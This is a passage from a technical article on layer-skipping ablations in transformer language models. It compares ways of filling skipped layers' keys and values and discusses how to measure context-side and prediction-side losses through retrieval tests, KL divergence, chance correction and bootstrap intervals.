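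Ben-Artzy and Schwartz conclude that a model first gathers information from earlier tokens and then processes it internally. The results on capitals and arithmetic fit this well, but those for Mistral on SQuAD don't, since it needed almost all its layers on the context. Newer results from Johnston and Smith also limit the claim about the top half. They applied the identity fill to the top half of Llama-3.1-8B on long documents, and the loss rose by 0.56 nats on words the model couldn't copy from earlier in the text, even though they ran every layer on the last 4,096 prompt tokens.

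### Leaving the keys and values out

When He and colleagues skipped the last third of Qwen3-VL-8B's layers for every prompt token except the last, they used the identity fill, then repeated the test with no fill.

| Fill | GSM8K | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| intact model | 81.50 | 65.49 |
| identity | 80.21 | 63.13 |
| none | 2.05 | 1.18 |

If the missing keys and values were not filled in, each answer token in the upper third of the layers could attend only to the last prompt token and the answer so far. He et al. conclude that the deep layers' additions to the prompt states are redundant, but that those layers' keys and values are indispensable.

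Part of this collapse may occur because attention weights always add up to 1. If a token normally gives 90% of its attention to the prompt, 8% to itself and 2% to another answer token, then without the prompt the last two shares become 80% and 20%. The layer then adds ten times as much of each value as usual, which never happened in training. Fine-tuned models can learn to work without the prompt's entries, so scores from before fine-tuning don't show how much information the upper layers take from the prompt.

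The choice between leaving out missing keys and values and filling them in can reverse a conclusion. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, trained models that run the same layers up to eight times and can stop earlier on some tokens. On average, tokens stopped after about three repetitions. When a later token ran for more repetitions than an earlier one, the earlier token had no keys and values for the extra repetitions. Wu and colleagues either left these out or reused the keys and values from the repetition where the earlier token had stopped. They compared the loss with that of a model that ran every token for the same average number of repetitions.

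| Model size | Missing keys and values left out | Last keys and values reused |
|---|---|---|
| 140 million parameters | +0.043 bits per byte | −0.019 |
| 370 million | +0.035 | −0.020 |
| 770 million | +0.028 | −0.022 |

Stopping early looks harmful in one column and helpful in the other. Copying suits looped models because every repetition uses the same matrices, so old keys still work with the new queries.

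Even when the identity fill works, its keys and values are far from the real ones. He and colleagues compared the last 12 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B with and without the identity fill. Cosine similarity between the two versions fell to 0.71 for the prompt tokens' hidden states and 0.46 for their values, but stayed above 0.96 for the attention output at the answer tokens. The researchers suggest that errors at individual tokens cancel out when attention averages over many of them.

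This would work if the errors were independent, because averaging over $m$ tokens with equal weights would then shrink the error by a factor of $\sqrt m$. Averaging over 100 tokens would reduce it to a tenth. But when attention picks out a single token, no errors cancel. Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.96 can still differ by 28% of that length. The answer tokens also attend to themselves and to each other, and their keys and values come from the full model, which raises the similarity.

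### Predicting the missing states

The identity fill assumes that the skipped layers would have left the state unchanged. Comparing states in the lower and upper layers on other texts might give a better guess. RidgeFill, a November 2026 preprint by two independent researchers, Johnston and Smith, does this with a separate linear map for each skipped layer. They have published their code and their results for each document.

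They ran the intact model over calibration texts and recorded the state $h_t^{s-1}$ that entered the block and the state $h_t^{l-1}$ that entered each later layer, for every token $t$. They then chose the matrix $A_l$ and the vector $b_l$ that minimise

$$\sum_t \big\lVert h_t^{l-1} - (A_l h_t^{s-1} + b_l)\big\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert A_l\rVert_F^2.$$

The first part is the squared prediction error. The second part is a penalty on large entries in $A_l$, which keeps the map from fitting accidents of the calibration texts. This is ridge regression, and it has an exact solution. If the rows of $X$ and $Y_l$ contain the lower and upper states after subtracting their means $\mu$ and $\mu_l$, then

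$$A_l = Y_l^\top X\,(X^\top X+\alpha I)^{-1}, \qquad b_l = \mu_l - A_l\mu.$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, the fit used about 835,000 tokens from 71 documents and took 24 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The model's own weights don't change.

No map of this kind can be exact on every prompt, because it uses only one token's own state, while the skipped layers would have brought in information from other tokens through attention. Johnston and Smith proved this for a simplified attention layer.

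They compared three fills on 126 long documents for Llama-3.1-8B and 90 for Qwen3-8B. Layers above a certain depth skipped all but the last 4,096 tokens of the prompt. They scored roughly the last 512 tokens of each document, excluding tokens in any eight-token sequence that had already appeared. The table gives the added loss in nats per token.

| Model | Layers that ran on the whole prompt | No fill | Identity | Linear map |
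|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 of 32 | 1.983 | 0.409 | 0.804 |
| | 12 of 32 | 1.591 | 0.505 | 1.006 |
| | 16 of 32 | 1.471 | 0.563 | 0.085 |
| | 20 of 32 | 1.225 | 0.406 | 0.030 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9 of 36 | 0.655 | −0.004 | 0.042 |
| | 13 of 36 | 0.243 | 0.026 | 0.044 |
| | 18 of 36 | 0.122 | 0.033 | 0.030 |
| | 22 of 36 | 0.155 | 0.019 | 0.023 |

With 16 or 20 layers intact, the linear map removes most of the loss that the identity fill causes in Llama. Johnston and Smith recorded their predictions in their own log, then repeated these two comparisons on 30 new documents and found differences of similar size. Training the fill improves it only slightly more. SwiftKV, whose developers trained replacement projections on about 680 million tokens, added 0.061 nats of loss with 16 layers intact and the same 4,096 exact tokens.

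With 8 or 12 layers intact, the linear map did worse than the identity fill, and it did especially badly on the longest documents. With 12 layers intact, it was worse than no fill on 32 of the 36 documents with at least 64,000 tokens, and on none of the 90 shorter ones. On the worst document, 128,000 tokens of source code, the added loss was 8.19 nats with the map and 0.74 with no fill. The longest calibration text had only about 28,000 tokens, so the maps may not work well at later positions, but Johnston and Smith didn't test whether longer calibration texts would help.

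In Qwen3-8B, the identity fill and the linear map have almost the same average loss at every depth, but the map is far better when the model has to find a particular fact in the filled part of the prompt.

The linear map's errors are also almost independent from one token to the next, with a correlation of only about 0.2 between neighbours in an early test. They therefore tend to cancel when a later token averages over many earlier ones, but not when it has to copy one exactly. In another early test, Johnston and Smith hid seven-digit numbers in long prompts, and in 13 of 17 wrong answers only the last digit was wrong, such as 4729999 instead of 4729995.

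### Restoring the exact keys or values

A splice test replaces one part of the fill with what the intact model would have computed. If the loss falls, that part contributed to the damage. Johnston and Smith ran this test on the keys, the values and both together, in all the filled attention layers at once. They also tried multiplying the filled keys by a single number for each key-value head, the ratio of the exact keys' length to the predicted keys' length on recent prompt tokens that had run every layer.

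| Added loss in nats | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear map | 1.006 | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| with exact keys | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.143 |
| with exact values | 0.120 | 0.012 | 0.046 |
| with exact keys and values | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| with rescaled keys | 0.502 | 0.024 | 0.039 |

These runs kept 12 of the 32 layers intact in both Llama and Qwen3.5-9B, and 13 of the 36 in Qwen3-8B. With exact keys and values, Llama's added loss must be zero, because the skipped layers extend to the top of the model and affect the predictions only through the cache. Qwen3.5-9B still has a small added loss because 15 of its 20 upper layers maintain a running state, which the splice doesn't restore.

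Johnston and Smith locate Llama's error in the keys, since exact keys remove 97% of the added loss. But exact values remove 88%, so the two shares add up to far more than 100%. The reason is that wrong keys and wrong values do most of their damage together. Let $\hat\alpha$ and $\hat v$ be the attention weights and values with the fill. The error in what a token receives is

$$\sum_j \hat\alpha_{ij}\hat v_j - \sum_j \alpha_{ij}v_j = \sum_j(\hat\alpha_{ij}-\alpha_{ij})\,v_j + \sum_j\alpha_{ij}(\hat v_j-v_j) + \sum_j(\hat\alpha_{ij}-\alpha_{ij})(\hat v_j-v_j).$$

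If the query is unchanged, exact keys leave only the middle term in that layer, and exact values leave only the first. In Llama, wrong values alone raised the loss by 0.031 nats and wrong keys alone by 0.120. Both together raised it by 1.006, so their interaction accounts for the remaining 0.855.

A retrieval test gives better evidence that the keys are the problem. The model had to find items hidden in the filled part of the prompt, and it scored 60.7 with the linear map and 99.6 when intact. Using exact keys closed almost the whole gap, while using exact values closed only about half. This makes sense because the model has to attend to the right token before that token's value can help.

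In Qwen3-8B, restoring only the keys more than tripled the loss, while restoring both keys and values removed nearly all of it. The fill's keys and values are both wrong, but their errors seem to fit together (the interaction is −0.144 nats). A part may therefore have been harmful even if replacing it alone increases the loss, so experimenters should always test all the combinations.

Rescaling the keys halved Llama's added loss, from 1.006 to 0.502 nats. Key length matters because attention weights depend exponentially on $q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt d$. Suppose a filled token should have a score of 4 and a recent token with an exact key has a score of 3. The filled token should get 2.7 times as much attention ($e^{4-3}$). If its key is half the proper length, its score is 2 and it gets only 0.37 times as much ($e^{2-3}$). Both Qwen models normalise their keys, which corrects most of the error in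 length, and rescaling hardly helped them. Rescaling Llama's values in the same way increased the added loss to 1.103 nats.

The damage also depends on the token. In a small test on Llama, the fill's error was nearly the same size for all types of token, but only 5% of the tokens accounted for 80% of the damage, as estimated from gradients. Johnston and Smith then ran every layer for the 10% of prompt tokens that received the most attention from the last 64 tokens before the scored text. This reduced the added loss from 1.006 to 0.067 nats, while running every layer for the same number of randomly chosen tokens reduced it only to 0.911.

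### How much of the loss comes from the fill

A context-side loss has two possible sources. The skipped layers may have computed something about the text that later tokens need, or the fill may produce keys and values that later layers can't use properly. In Llama, rescaling the keys removed 0.504 of the 1.006 nats of loss. The rescaling uses only one number per head, which can't encode the content of a 100,000-token document, so this part of the loss came from a mismatch in the fill. Reporting the full loss as the value of the skipped computation would overstate that value by at least a factor of two.

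The mismatch can also distort estimates of which layers are important. Suppose an experimenter measures how much Llama's context depends on layers 13 to 16 by comparing a run with 12 intact layers to a run with 16. Running these four layers on the context lowers the loss by 0.92 nats with the linear map and by 0.12 with no fill, but raises it by 0.06 with the identity fill. The four layers are the same in all three comparisons, so the large drop with the linear map mostly reflects how badly the map works with only 12 intact layers.

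If a fill uses only the lower layers' states and the loss stays low, the model can predict well without running the skipped layers on the context. The smallest increase in loss among several such fills is therefore an upper limit on how much that computation lowers the loss. For the top half of Llama, the identity fill gives a limit of 0.563 nats, the linear map lowers it to 0.085, and SwiftKV's trained fill lowers it to 0.061.

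A fitted map can hide a real dependence, as the linear repair can in Su and colleagues' whole-model ablations, because its matrices contain information about what the skipped layers usually do. The identity fill adds no such information, so it is a better test of whether the intact lower state is enough, but its loss includes the effect of any mismatch. Experimenters should therefore report the identity fill and at least one fitted fill, and use splices to find the cause if the results conflict.

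## Measuring the loss on each side

Once the experimenter has chosen a fill, each of the four runs gives an average loss. The table shows invented losses for one block, in nats per token.

| | Earlier positions run the block | Earlier positions skip it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting position runs the block | $J_{00}=2.00$ | $J_{10}=2.05$ |
| Predicting position skips it | $J_{01}=3.10$ | $J_{11}=3.40$ |

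Skipping the block only in the context raises the loss by $2.05-2.00=0.05$ nats, which increases perplexity by 5%. Skipping it only in the prediction raises the loss by $3.10-2.00=1.10$ nats, which triples perplexity. The interaction is $3.40-2.05-3.10+2.00=0.25$ nats, and the three terms add up to the 1.40 nats that skipping the block in both would add.

The small rise in average loss doesn't show that this block is hardly needed to represent the context, because it could come from a large rise on a few tokens. Suppose the model can predict 98% of the scored tokens from the last few sentences, and the context-side ablation doesn't change their loss. The other 2% depend on something much earlier, such as a name or a number. If the loss on those tokens rises by 2.5 nats, the average rises by only $0.02\times 2.5=0.05$ nats, but the probability of a name that the model had predicted with probability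 0.60 falls to 0.05. If the loss had instead risen by 0.05 nats on every token, the average would be the same, but the name would still have a probability of 0.57.

Distant text helps models predict many tokens. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) tested three long-context models with contexts of 2,000 to 64,000 tokens. In almost all settings, doubling the context improved predictions for more than 40% of tokens, and more predictions improved than got worse. But these counts treat a gain of 0.001 nats the same as a gain of 5 nats, so a small number of tokens could account for most of the benefit.

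The total benefit can also be small. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, trained GPT-2-type models on Wikipedia and found that extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%, or 0.04 nats. An ablation that made those 512 extra tokens useless would therefore add only about 0.04 nats. They reported the damage from altering the distant context as a share of what that context contributes. For a layer ablation that covers only the distant context, the same ratio is

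$$\frac{J_{10}-J_{00}}{J_{\text{cut}}-J_{00}},$$

where $J_{\text{cut}}$ is the intact model's loss without the distant text. If cutting the text raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.06, a context cost of 0.05 is five sixths of everything the distant text contributes. If it raises the loss to 2.50, the same cost is only a tenth.

O'Connor and Andreas trained a new model for each way of altering the text, to separate lost information from the effect of unfamiliar input. For example, deleting every distant word except the nouns removed only 20% of the usable information for tokens soon after the altered text, but it hurt the predictions of a model that had not trained on such text much more. A layer ablation doesn't retrain the model, so its ratio includes both effects and can exceed 100% if the fill disrupts the later layers.

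### Novel tokens and key tokens

An experimenter can avoid this dilution by scoring only the tokens that the ablation could affect. Johnston and Smith used two subsets of the scored text.

A novel token is one that isn't part of any run of eight tokens that already appeared in the prompt. This definition excludes passages the model can copy, such as a repeated licence header. Most novel tokens still depend mainly on nearby text, so this subset only partly solves the problem.

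A key token is one that the intact model predicts much worse without the distant context. With $\ell_t$ for the intact model's loss on token $t$, the condition is

$$\ell_t(\text{last 4,096 tokens}) - \ell_t(\text{whole context}) > 2 \text{ nats}.$$

A difference of 2 nats means the whole context makes the right token more than seven times as probable. Johnston and Smith found the key tokens once, with the intact model, and used the same list for every fill. If they had made a new list for each ablated model, they would have compared the fills on different tokens.

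The table compares fills in Qwen3-8B when 13 of its 36 layers ran on the whole prompt and the other 23 ran only on the last 4,096 tokens. The last column is the share of hidden facts the model found in the filled part of the prompt.

| Fill | Added loss, novel tokens | Added loss, key tokens | Facts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| intact model | 0 | 0 | 98.7% |
| identity | 0.026 | 1.833 | 44.0% |
| linear map | 0.044 | 1.434 | 93.7% |
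| none | 0.243 | 3.072 | 0.0% |

The identity fill is better than the linear map by 0.019 nats on novel tokens, which looks negligible. The linear map is better by 0.40 nats on key tokens, and it recovers more than twice as many of the hidden facts.

Only 344 of the roughly 44,000 scored tokens, about 0.8%, were key tokens. An advantage of 0.40 nats on these tokens changes the average over all scored tokens by about 0.003 nats. Small differences on ordinary tokens can easily outweigh this change.

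Because key tokens are rare, the results for them are noisy. When Johnston and Smith repeated part of the comparison for Llama-3.1-8B on 30 new documents, they found only 49 key tokens, spread across 16 of the documents. The linear map again had the lower loss, but the confidence intervals for the difference included zero.

The selection also introduces a bias, because it favours tokens on which the intact model happened to do well. Even an equally good model would tend to do slightly worse on them. This probably inflates the added loss on key tokens, but it affects all fills similarly, so comparing two fills is safer than interpreting the added loss for either one alone.

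Finally, because the cut is at 4,096 tokens, this tests only distant context. In a text shorter than that, no token can be a key token, even if the model depends heavily on something 1,000 tokens back. An experimenter who also skips the block at nearby positions needs a shorter cut.

LongPPL, a version of perplexity by Fang and colleagues, gives more weight to tokens that benefit from a long context, but this weighting isn't useful for every text. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tested how well several measures track the success of different reasoning strategies in Gemma-3 4B. The rank correlation was 0.82 for ordinary perplexity but 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL. The reasoning texts were short, which may be why the weighting didn't help.

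### Finding facts in the ablated region

A retrieval test directly measures whether the model can still use information from the context. The experimenter hides a fact, such as a seven-digit number assigned to a key, in a long prompt and asks for it at the end. RULER, the set of long-context tests that Johnston and Smith used, includes several such tasks, some with multiple facts to find.

The fact has to be in the filled region, the part of the prompt where the layers were skipped. If half of the facts were in the last 4,096 tokens, where every layer ran, the model would probably find nearly all of that half with any fill. The identity fill's score would then rise from 44% to about 72% and the linear map's from 94% to about 97%, halving the difference between them. Johnston and Smith therefore counted only prompts with all the facts in the filled region. In one task with four facts per prompt,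 none of the 25 prompts at the shortest length, 8K tokens, met this condition.

Prompt length also affects the result. For Llama-3.1-8B with 12 of its 32 layers intact, Johnston and Smith give two figures for the linear map's advantage over the identity fill, 49.1 and 39.7 points. The two figures cover different lengths:

| Prompt lengths | Prompts | Linear map | Identity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
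| 8K to 32K tokens | 136 | 60.7% | 11.6% | 49.1 points |
| 8K to 64K tokens | 216 | 49.4% | 9.7% | 39.7 points |

At 64K tokens, the linear map found only 30.3% of the facts, and its advantage shrank to 23.8 points. Including the 80 prompts at this length lowered the average. The Qwen3-8B tests stopped at 32K tokens, so their 49.6-point difference should be compared with Llama's 49.1.

A retrieval test can find errors that barely affect average loss. If a model copies a 1,000-digit number with one wrong digit and loses 5 nats on that digit, the average loss rises by 0.005 nats. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for a common class of transformers. If such a model copies every prefix of an endless string of zeros and ones with certainty, it copies some other strings wrongly, and its average loss on them approaches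 zero as they get longer. The researchers tested this with strings of zeros, some of which ended in a one. In Gemma 3 4B, the results were noisy but followed the predicted trend.

*Giraffe* had already reported in 2023 that perplexity was less sensitive than a retrieval task to declining use of the context, and that the two measures ranked models differently.

Retrieval tests that are too easy can also miss damage. With an early version of Johnston and Smith's method, Qwen3.8-27B found all 96 facts in their own tests, but only 8 of 20 and 6 of 20 on two harder RULER tasks. The unaltered model found all 20 on both tasks.

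A perfect score on a good retrieval test doesn't mean that the context is intact. When Johnston and Smith ran every layer for a tenth of Llama's prompt tokens, chosen by attention, the model found 99.5% of the hidden facts, about the same as the intact model, but its loss on key tokens was 0.41 nats higher. Without those extra exact tokens, the model found far more facts with the linear map than with the identity fill, but its loss on key tokens was also higher, at 3.27 nats compared with 2.22. In a retrieval test, the model answers an explicit question about a distinctive fact, whereas a key token in ordinary text may depend on the context in a less obvious way. Experimenters should therefore report both retrieval accuracy and loss on key tokens.

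### Measuring a change in the prediction

On the prediction side, skipping a block can affect nearly every token, so dilution is usually less of a problem. But a prediction can change in several ways, and each measure captures only some of them.

Experimenters usually measure added loss with teacher forcing. They feed the model a fixed text, so it predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even where the ablated model would have written something else. This makes the four runs comparable and keeps mistakes from accumulating. But the loss at each position depends only on the probability the model gave the actual next token, so it doesn't measure how the model distributed the remaining probability.

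Loss also combines the order of the tokens with the model's confidence. In a simplified case that Veličković and colleagues analyse, a model chooses between two answers, gives its choice a probability $c$ every time, and is right a fraction $a$ of the time. Its average loss is

$$-a\ln c-(1-a)\ln(1-c).$$

A model that is right 90% of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has a loss of 0.47 nats. A model that is right only 85% of the time but has a confidence of 0.85 has a lower loss, 0.42. If the first model lowered its confidence to 0.90, its loss would fall to 0.33 even though its answers stayed the same.

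Skipping a block could make a model overconfident. An experimenter can check for this by dividing the ablated model's scores by a single number, fitted on separate text, before applying the softmax. This changes the model's confidence but not how it ranks the tokens, so any loss it removes came from wrong confidence.

The KL divergence compares the whole distributions. With $p$ for the intact model's prediction and $q$ for the ablated model's,

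$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where the sum covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero only if the two predictions are identical, and it is never negative, so changes at different positions can't cancel out. It doesn't depend on which token actually came next, so it measures how far the ablated model has moved from the original and gives no information about whether its predictions have improved.

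Top-token agreement is the share of positions at which both models have the same most likely token. It is easy to interpret, but it does not measure changes in confidence that leave the top token the same. A switch between two almost equally likely tokens also counts as much as a serious error.

In an invented example, the vocabulary has only three tokens and the text continues with "Berlin":

| | "Berlin" | "the" | "a" | Added loss | KL | Same top token? |
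|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | | | |
| Ablation A | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.01 | no |
| Ablation B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.15 | yes |
| Ablation C | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.47 | 0.32 | yes |

Ablation A has the smallest KL divergence, but it is the only one that changes the top token. Ablation C improves the loss, although it moves the prediction furthest from the intact model's.

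On the context side, KL and agreement are diluted in the same way as average loss. When Johnston and Smith ran 12 of Qwen3.5-9B's 32 layers on the whole prompt and used no fill in the rest, the model agreed with the intact one on 96.8% of tokens, with a mean KL divergence of 0.045 nats and an added loss of 0.046 nats on novel tokens. But it found none of the facts hidden in the filled region, while the intact model found 99.8%.

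The choice of text can matter as much as the choice of measure. In Llama with 12 layers intact, the linear map agreed with the intact model on 91.4% of tokens and the identity fill on 85.1%, but the linear map's loss on novel tokens was twice the identity fill's. The agreement figures come from the intact model's own continuations of 20 documents, none longer than 32K tokens. The loss figures come from the original text of 126 documents of up to about 128K tokens, and the linear map failed mainly on the longest ones. The difference in texts may therefore explain the conflicting results more than the difference in measures does.

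In free generation, the ablated model writes its own answer, so its mistakes affect what it writes next. This is closer to how people use a model, and O'Connor and Andreas warn that likelihood results may not carry over to tasks such as question answering. But skipping the block throughout the answer also damages the context, so the score no longer measures prediction alone.

Scores on written answers also depend on length limits and on the rules for extracting answers. These can keep a model from scoring both with and without the ablation, and then a difference of zero doesn't show that the ablation was harmless. On one RULER task, Qwen3.8-27B scored 0% both with and without RidgeFill, because every answer reached the 30-token limit before giving the requested value. On LongBench v2, a set of 503 multiple-choice questions about long texts, about 185 answers from each version contained no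 choice that the scoring program could read.

### Correcting for chance

Accuracy after an ablation means little without the score for guessing. If $g$ is the accuracy of guessing, the share of the model's ability that remains is

$$\frac{\text{ablated accuracy}-g}{\text{intact accuracy}-g}.$$

ShortGPT lowers Gemma-3-12B's MMLU score from 71.46 to 23.81. Without the correction for guessing, the model appears to keep a third of its ability, but the corrected share is −3%, or effectively none. Uncorrected percentages therefore make MMLU performance seem more robust than performance on GSM8K, where guessing scores close to 0%.

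Percentages are also unstable when the intact model's score is low. If a model solves 4 of 100 problems before an ablation and 6 afterwards, its accuracy is 150% of the original, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Goel and colleagues warn that such percentages mostly reflect noise when the baseline accuracy is about 10% or lower.

The percentage of accuracy a model keeps is a noisy measure even when its baseline is moderate. On MATH-500, LLaDA scored 108% of its original accuracy with 2 layers removed, 87% with 4, 105% with 5 and 97% with 6. The intact model solved 38% of the 500 problems, which gives a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, or 6% of the baseline. Much of this variation could therefore be chance. The same percentage can also correspond to different losses in percentage points. On MBPP, a set of programming tasks, two versions of the diffusion model Dream-7B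 each kept 80% of their accuracy, but one fell from 44% to 35% and the other from 75% to 60%.

Percentages of an added loss cause the same problem. Restoring the exact keys reduced the added loss by 97% in Llama, or 0.98 nats. In Qwen3-8B it increased the added loss by 222%, but this was only 0.10 nats. Experimenters should always give the absolute values alongside the percentages.

### Means, medians and paired intervals

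Johnston and Smith compared Qwen3.8-27B with and without RidgeFill on 100 documents, scoring 512 tokens after the first 32K tokens of each. The mean KL divergence was 0.266 nats, but the median across positions was only 0.004. In 5 of the documents, at least half of the scored text repeated earlier text word for word, and these 5 account for about three quarters of the mean.

Those 5 documents had an even larger effect on the added loss, which averaged −0.214 nats, as if skipping layers had improved the model. They account for 97% of this apparent improvement, and about two thirds of it comes from a single document of source code. On that document, the unaltered model had a loss of 14.37 nats per token, worse than the 12.4 nats it would get by guessing uniformly over its vocabulary. With RidgeFill, the loss was 0.005 because that version copied the repeated text correctly.

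This doesn't mean that RidgeFill repaired the model. Both versions used weights compressed to about 4 bits, so Johnston and Smith also ran the full-precision model on 25 documents. They chose most of these because the two versions disagreed strongly on them. On 22 of the 25, the full-precision model was closer to the version without RidgeFill.

Reporting only the median has the opposite problem. In the invented example at the start of this section, 98% of tokens have no added loss on the context side, so the median is zero however badly the model predicts the rest. Reporting the mean, the median and the worst few documents together is much more informative.

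Experimenters should compare the two versions document by document to tell whether a difference in loss could be due to chance. Some texts are much easier to predict than others, but this affects both versions almost equally. Suppose each version's losses on 90 documents have a standard deviation of 0.8 nats, and the correlation between the two versions' losses is 0.999. If the experimenter ignores the pairing, the 95% confidence interval for the mean difference is about ±0.23 nats. Subtracting the two losses for each document first narrows the interval to about ±0.007 nats.

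Johnston and Smith calculated their intervals by bootstrapping. For the loss, they drew a new set of documents at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and averaged the paired differences. They repeated this 5,000 times and used the spread of the averages to set the interval. Resampling should use whole documents because the tokens within one document are not independent. For the four-run experiment, calculating $J_{11}-J_{10}-J_{01}+J_{00}$ for each document and resampling those values gives an interval for the interaction.

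In Qwen3-8B, the two fills differed by 0.019 nats, with an interval of 0.012 to 0.025. The identity fill's advantage on novel tokens is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, at least for this kind of text. These tokens are still a poor test of whether the model can use the distant context.

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that an ablation is harmless. With RidgeFill, Qwen3.8-27B's score on LongBench v2 changed by −1.4 points (interval −5.0 to +2.2), so a loss of several points remains possible.

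Bootstrapping also fails when both versions answer everything correctly, because every resample gives a difference of zero. If a model makes no errors on $n$ independent questions, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$. The limit is 2.1% for 138 questions and 14% for 20. Johnston and Smith used it to avoid claiming more precision than their samples allowed.

### Equal losses can do unequal harm

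Suppose removing a block raises the average loss by 0.05 nats on each side. On the prediction side, this could mean that every correct token becomes 5% less probable, which would rarely change what the model writes. On the context side, the same increase could mean that the model can no longer recall most of the names and numbers from earlier in the text. The prediction-side increase could also be the more harmful one, if it falls mainly on the digits of a calculation. The average is the same in all these cases, so experimenters should look at how the loss is distributed on both sides.

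The loss increase from a context-side ablation also reflects only damage that affects the scored text. About 512 scored tokens at the end of a 128,000-token document can depend on only a small part of what came before, so the ablation may have damaged many facts that are irrelevant to those tokens. The keys and values for those facts remain altered in the cache, and the model could still fail a later question about them. By contrast, a prediction-side ablation directly affects the tokens being scored, so its immediate effect always appears in the loss.

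The increase in loss also has a different range on each side. When the ablation covers only distant text, removing that text entirely may raise the loss by just a few hundredths of a nat on average, as in O'Connor and Andreas's models. Damaging the prediction can raise it by 10 nats or more. In the invented example, the increase of 1.10 nats on the prediction side is 22 times the increase of 0.05 on the context side, but this doesn't mean that the block is 22 times as important for prediction.

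Comparing different blocks on the same side avoids some of these problems, since the scored tokens and the possible range stay the same. To compare the two sides, an experimenter can choose a practical task, such as finding a fact in a long document, and run all four combinations on the same prompts. If skipping the block in the context lowers retrieval accuracy from 95% to 45% and skipping it in the prediction lowers it to 85%, then skipping it in the context does more harm on that task, even if its average loss is much smaller.

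## Layers needed to represent the context

In most context-side experiments, what the upper layers compute at earlier tokens matters little for later predictions. Estimates of where these upper layers begin in 32-layer models range from about layer 13 to about layer 25, depending on the model and the task, and the choice of fill can shift them further.

### Hiding the examples in a translation prompt

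If later tokens don't need part of a prompt above a certain layer, hiding that part from that layer upwards should not hurt the model's performance. Sia, Mueller and Duh tested this in *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?* (2024), using translation between English and French. Each prompt had five example translations followed by a new sentence. The only labels were "Q:" and "A:", so the model had to work out the task from the examples.

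Sia and colleagues added $-\infty$ to the attention score of every example token from a chosen layer $\ell$ upwards, which makes its attention weight zero. They repeated this for each $\ell$ and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

Masking attention to the example tokens from layer $\ell$ upwards is a context-side ablation with no fill, applied only to those tokens. The last layer that can attend to them is $\ell-1$, and their keys and values at that layer depend only on their state after layer $\ell-2$. If masking from layer 15 upwards does not hurt performance, the example tokens need only the first 13 layers in full, plus the keys and values at layer 14.

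| Model | Layers | Layer from which masking the examples did little harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 32 | about 25 |
| BLOOM 3B | 30 | 15 to 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | about 16 into French, about 13 into English |

In Llama, moving the mask up by a few layers improved the translations from almost useless to almost as good as those made without a mask. The instruction-tuned version's scores levelled off at about the same layers. In GPT-Neo and BLOOM, the number of examples made little difference to the layer at which scores levelled off.

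When the sentence to be translated was hidden instead, Llama's scores began to recover only when the mask started much higher up, and they often levelled off just a few layers below the top. This makes sense because the examples convey only the task, which other tokens can pick up in the lower layers and pass on, whereas each new word of the translation depends on a different part of the sentence. The same difference may explain why Qwen3-VL-8B almost completely failed when He and colleagues left out the prompt's keys and values in the last third of the layers, since this removed the question as well as any less important text.

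Results were less uniform for code generation. In the 3-billion-parameter StarCoder2, the examples stopped mattering at about layer 19, and in the 7-billion-parameter version at layers 20 to 23. Llama 2, which wrote poor code even without a mask, improved gradually as the mask moved up, with no clear threshold.

Sia and colleagues also tried to teach Llama-3.1-8B to translate without examples by training a small add-on matrix in one layer at a time. This worked best in layers below the point where the model stops needing the examples. When they trained on only 400 sentence pairs for translation into English, it worked mainly in layers 10 to 15, which are roughly the layers where the model identifies the task when it is given examples.

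### Skipping one layer up to a random position

Csordás and colleagues tested the whole of the earlier text in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, skipping one layer up to a random boundary $t_s$. If $\bar h$ is the state in the altered run, the relative change in what a higher layer $l$ adds is

$$\max_{i>t_s}\frac{\lVert(h_i^l-h_i^{l-1})-(\bar h_i^l-\bar h_i^{l-1})\rVert}{\lVert h_i^l-h_i^{l-1}\rVert}.$$

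They took the maximum over positions and over several prompts. For the predictions, they measured the distance $\lVert p_i-\bar p_i\rVert$ between the two sets of probabilities.

Skipping a layer in the second half of the network hardly changed what the higher layers added at later positions, except for some skipped layers just below the top one. It also changed later predictions much less than skipping a layer in the first half did.

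The experiment used only 10 GSM8K problems and took each layer's maximum effect across the positions tested. A low maximum means the layer had little effect on any of those positions, but a high one could come from a single unusual token, so the exceptions near the top may not matter for ordinary text.

The distance between probabilities can also be small when the loss rises a lot. If the right token's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the loss rises by 4.6 nats, but the distance may be only about 0.01, out of a maximum of 1.41. Skipping layers one at a time doesn't test whether the model can work without its whole second half, because neighbouring layers can partly compensate for each other. GSM8K problems are also only a few sentences long, so this experiment provides no evidence about distant context.

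Csordás and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, and a weaker version of it in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. In Qwen 3 32B, however, the lower layers seemed not to build on one another's results from earlier tokens. The model began to combine information across tokens only at around layer 40 of 64, and did so mostly in a single layer. Skipping late layers still had less effect on its later predictions.

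Harder problems might need more layers for the context. To test this, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score,

$$d=\frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l},$$

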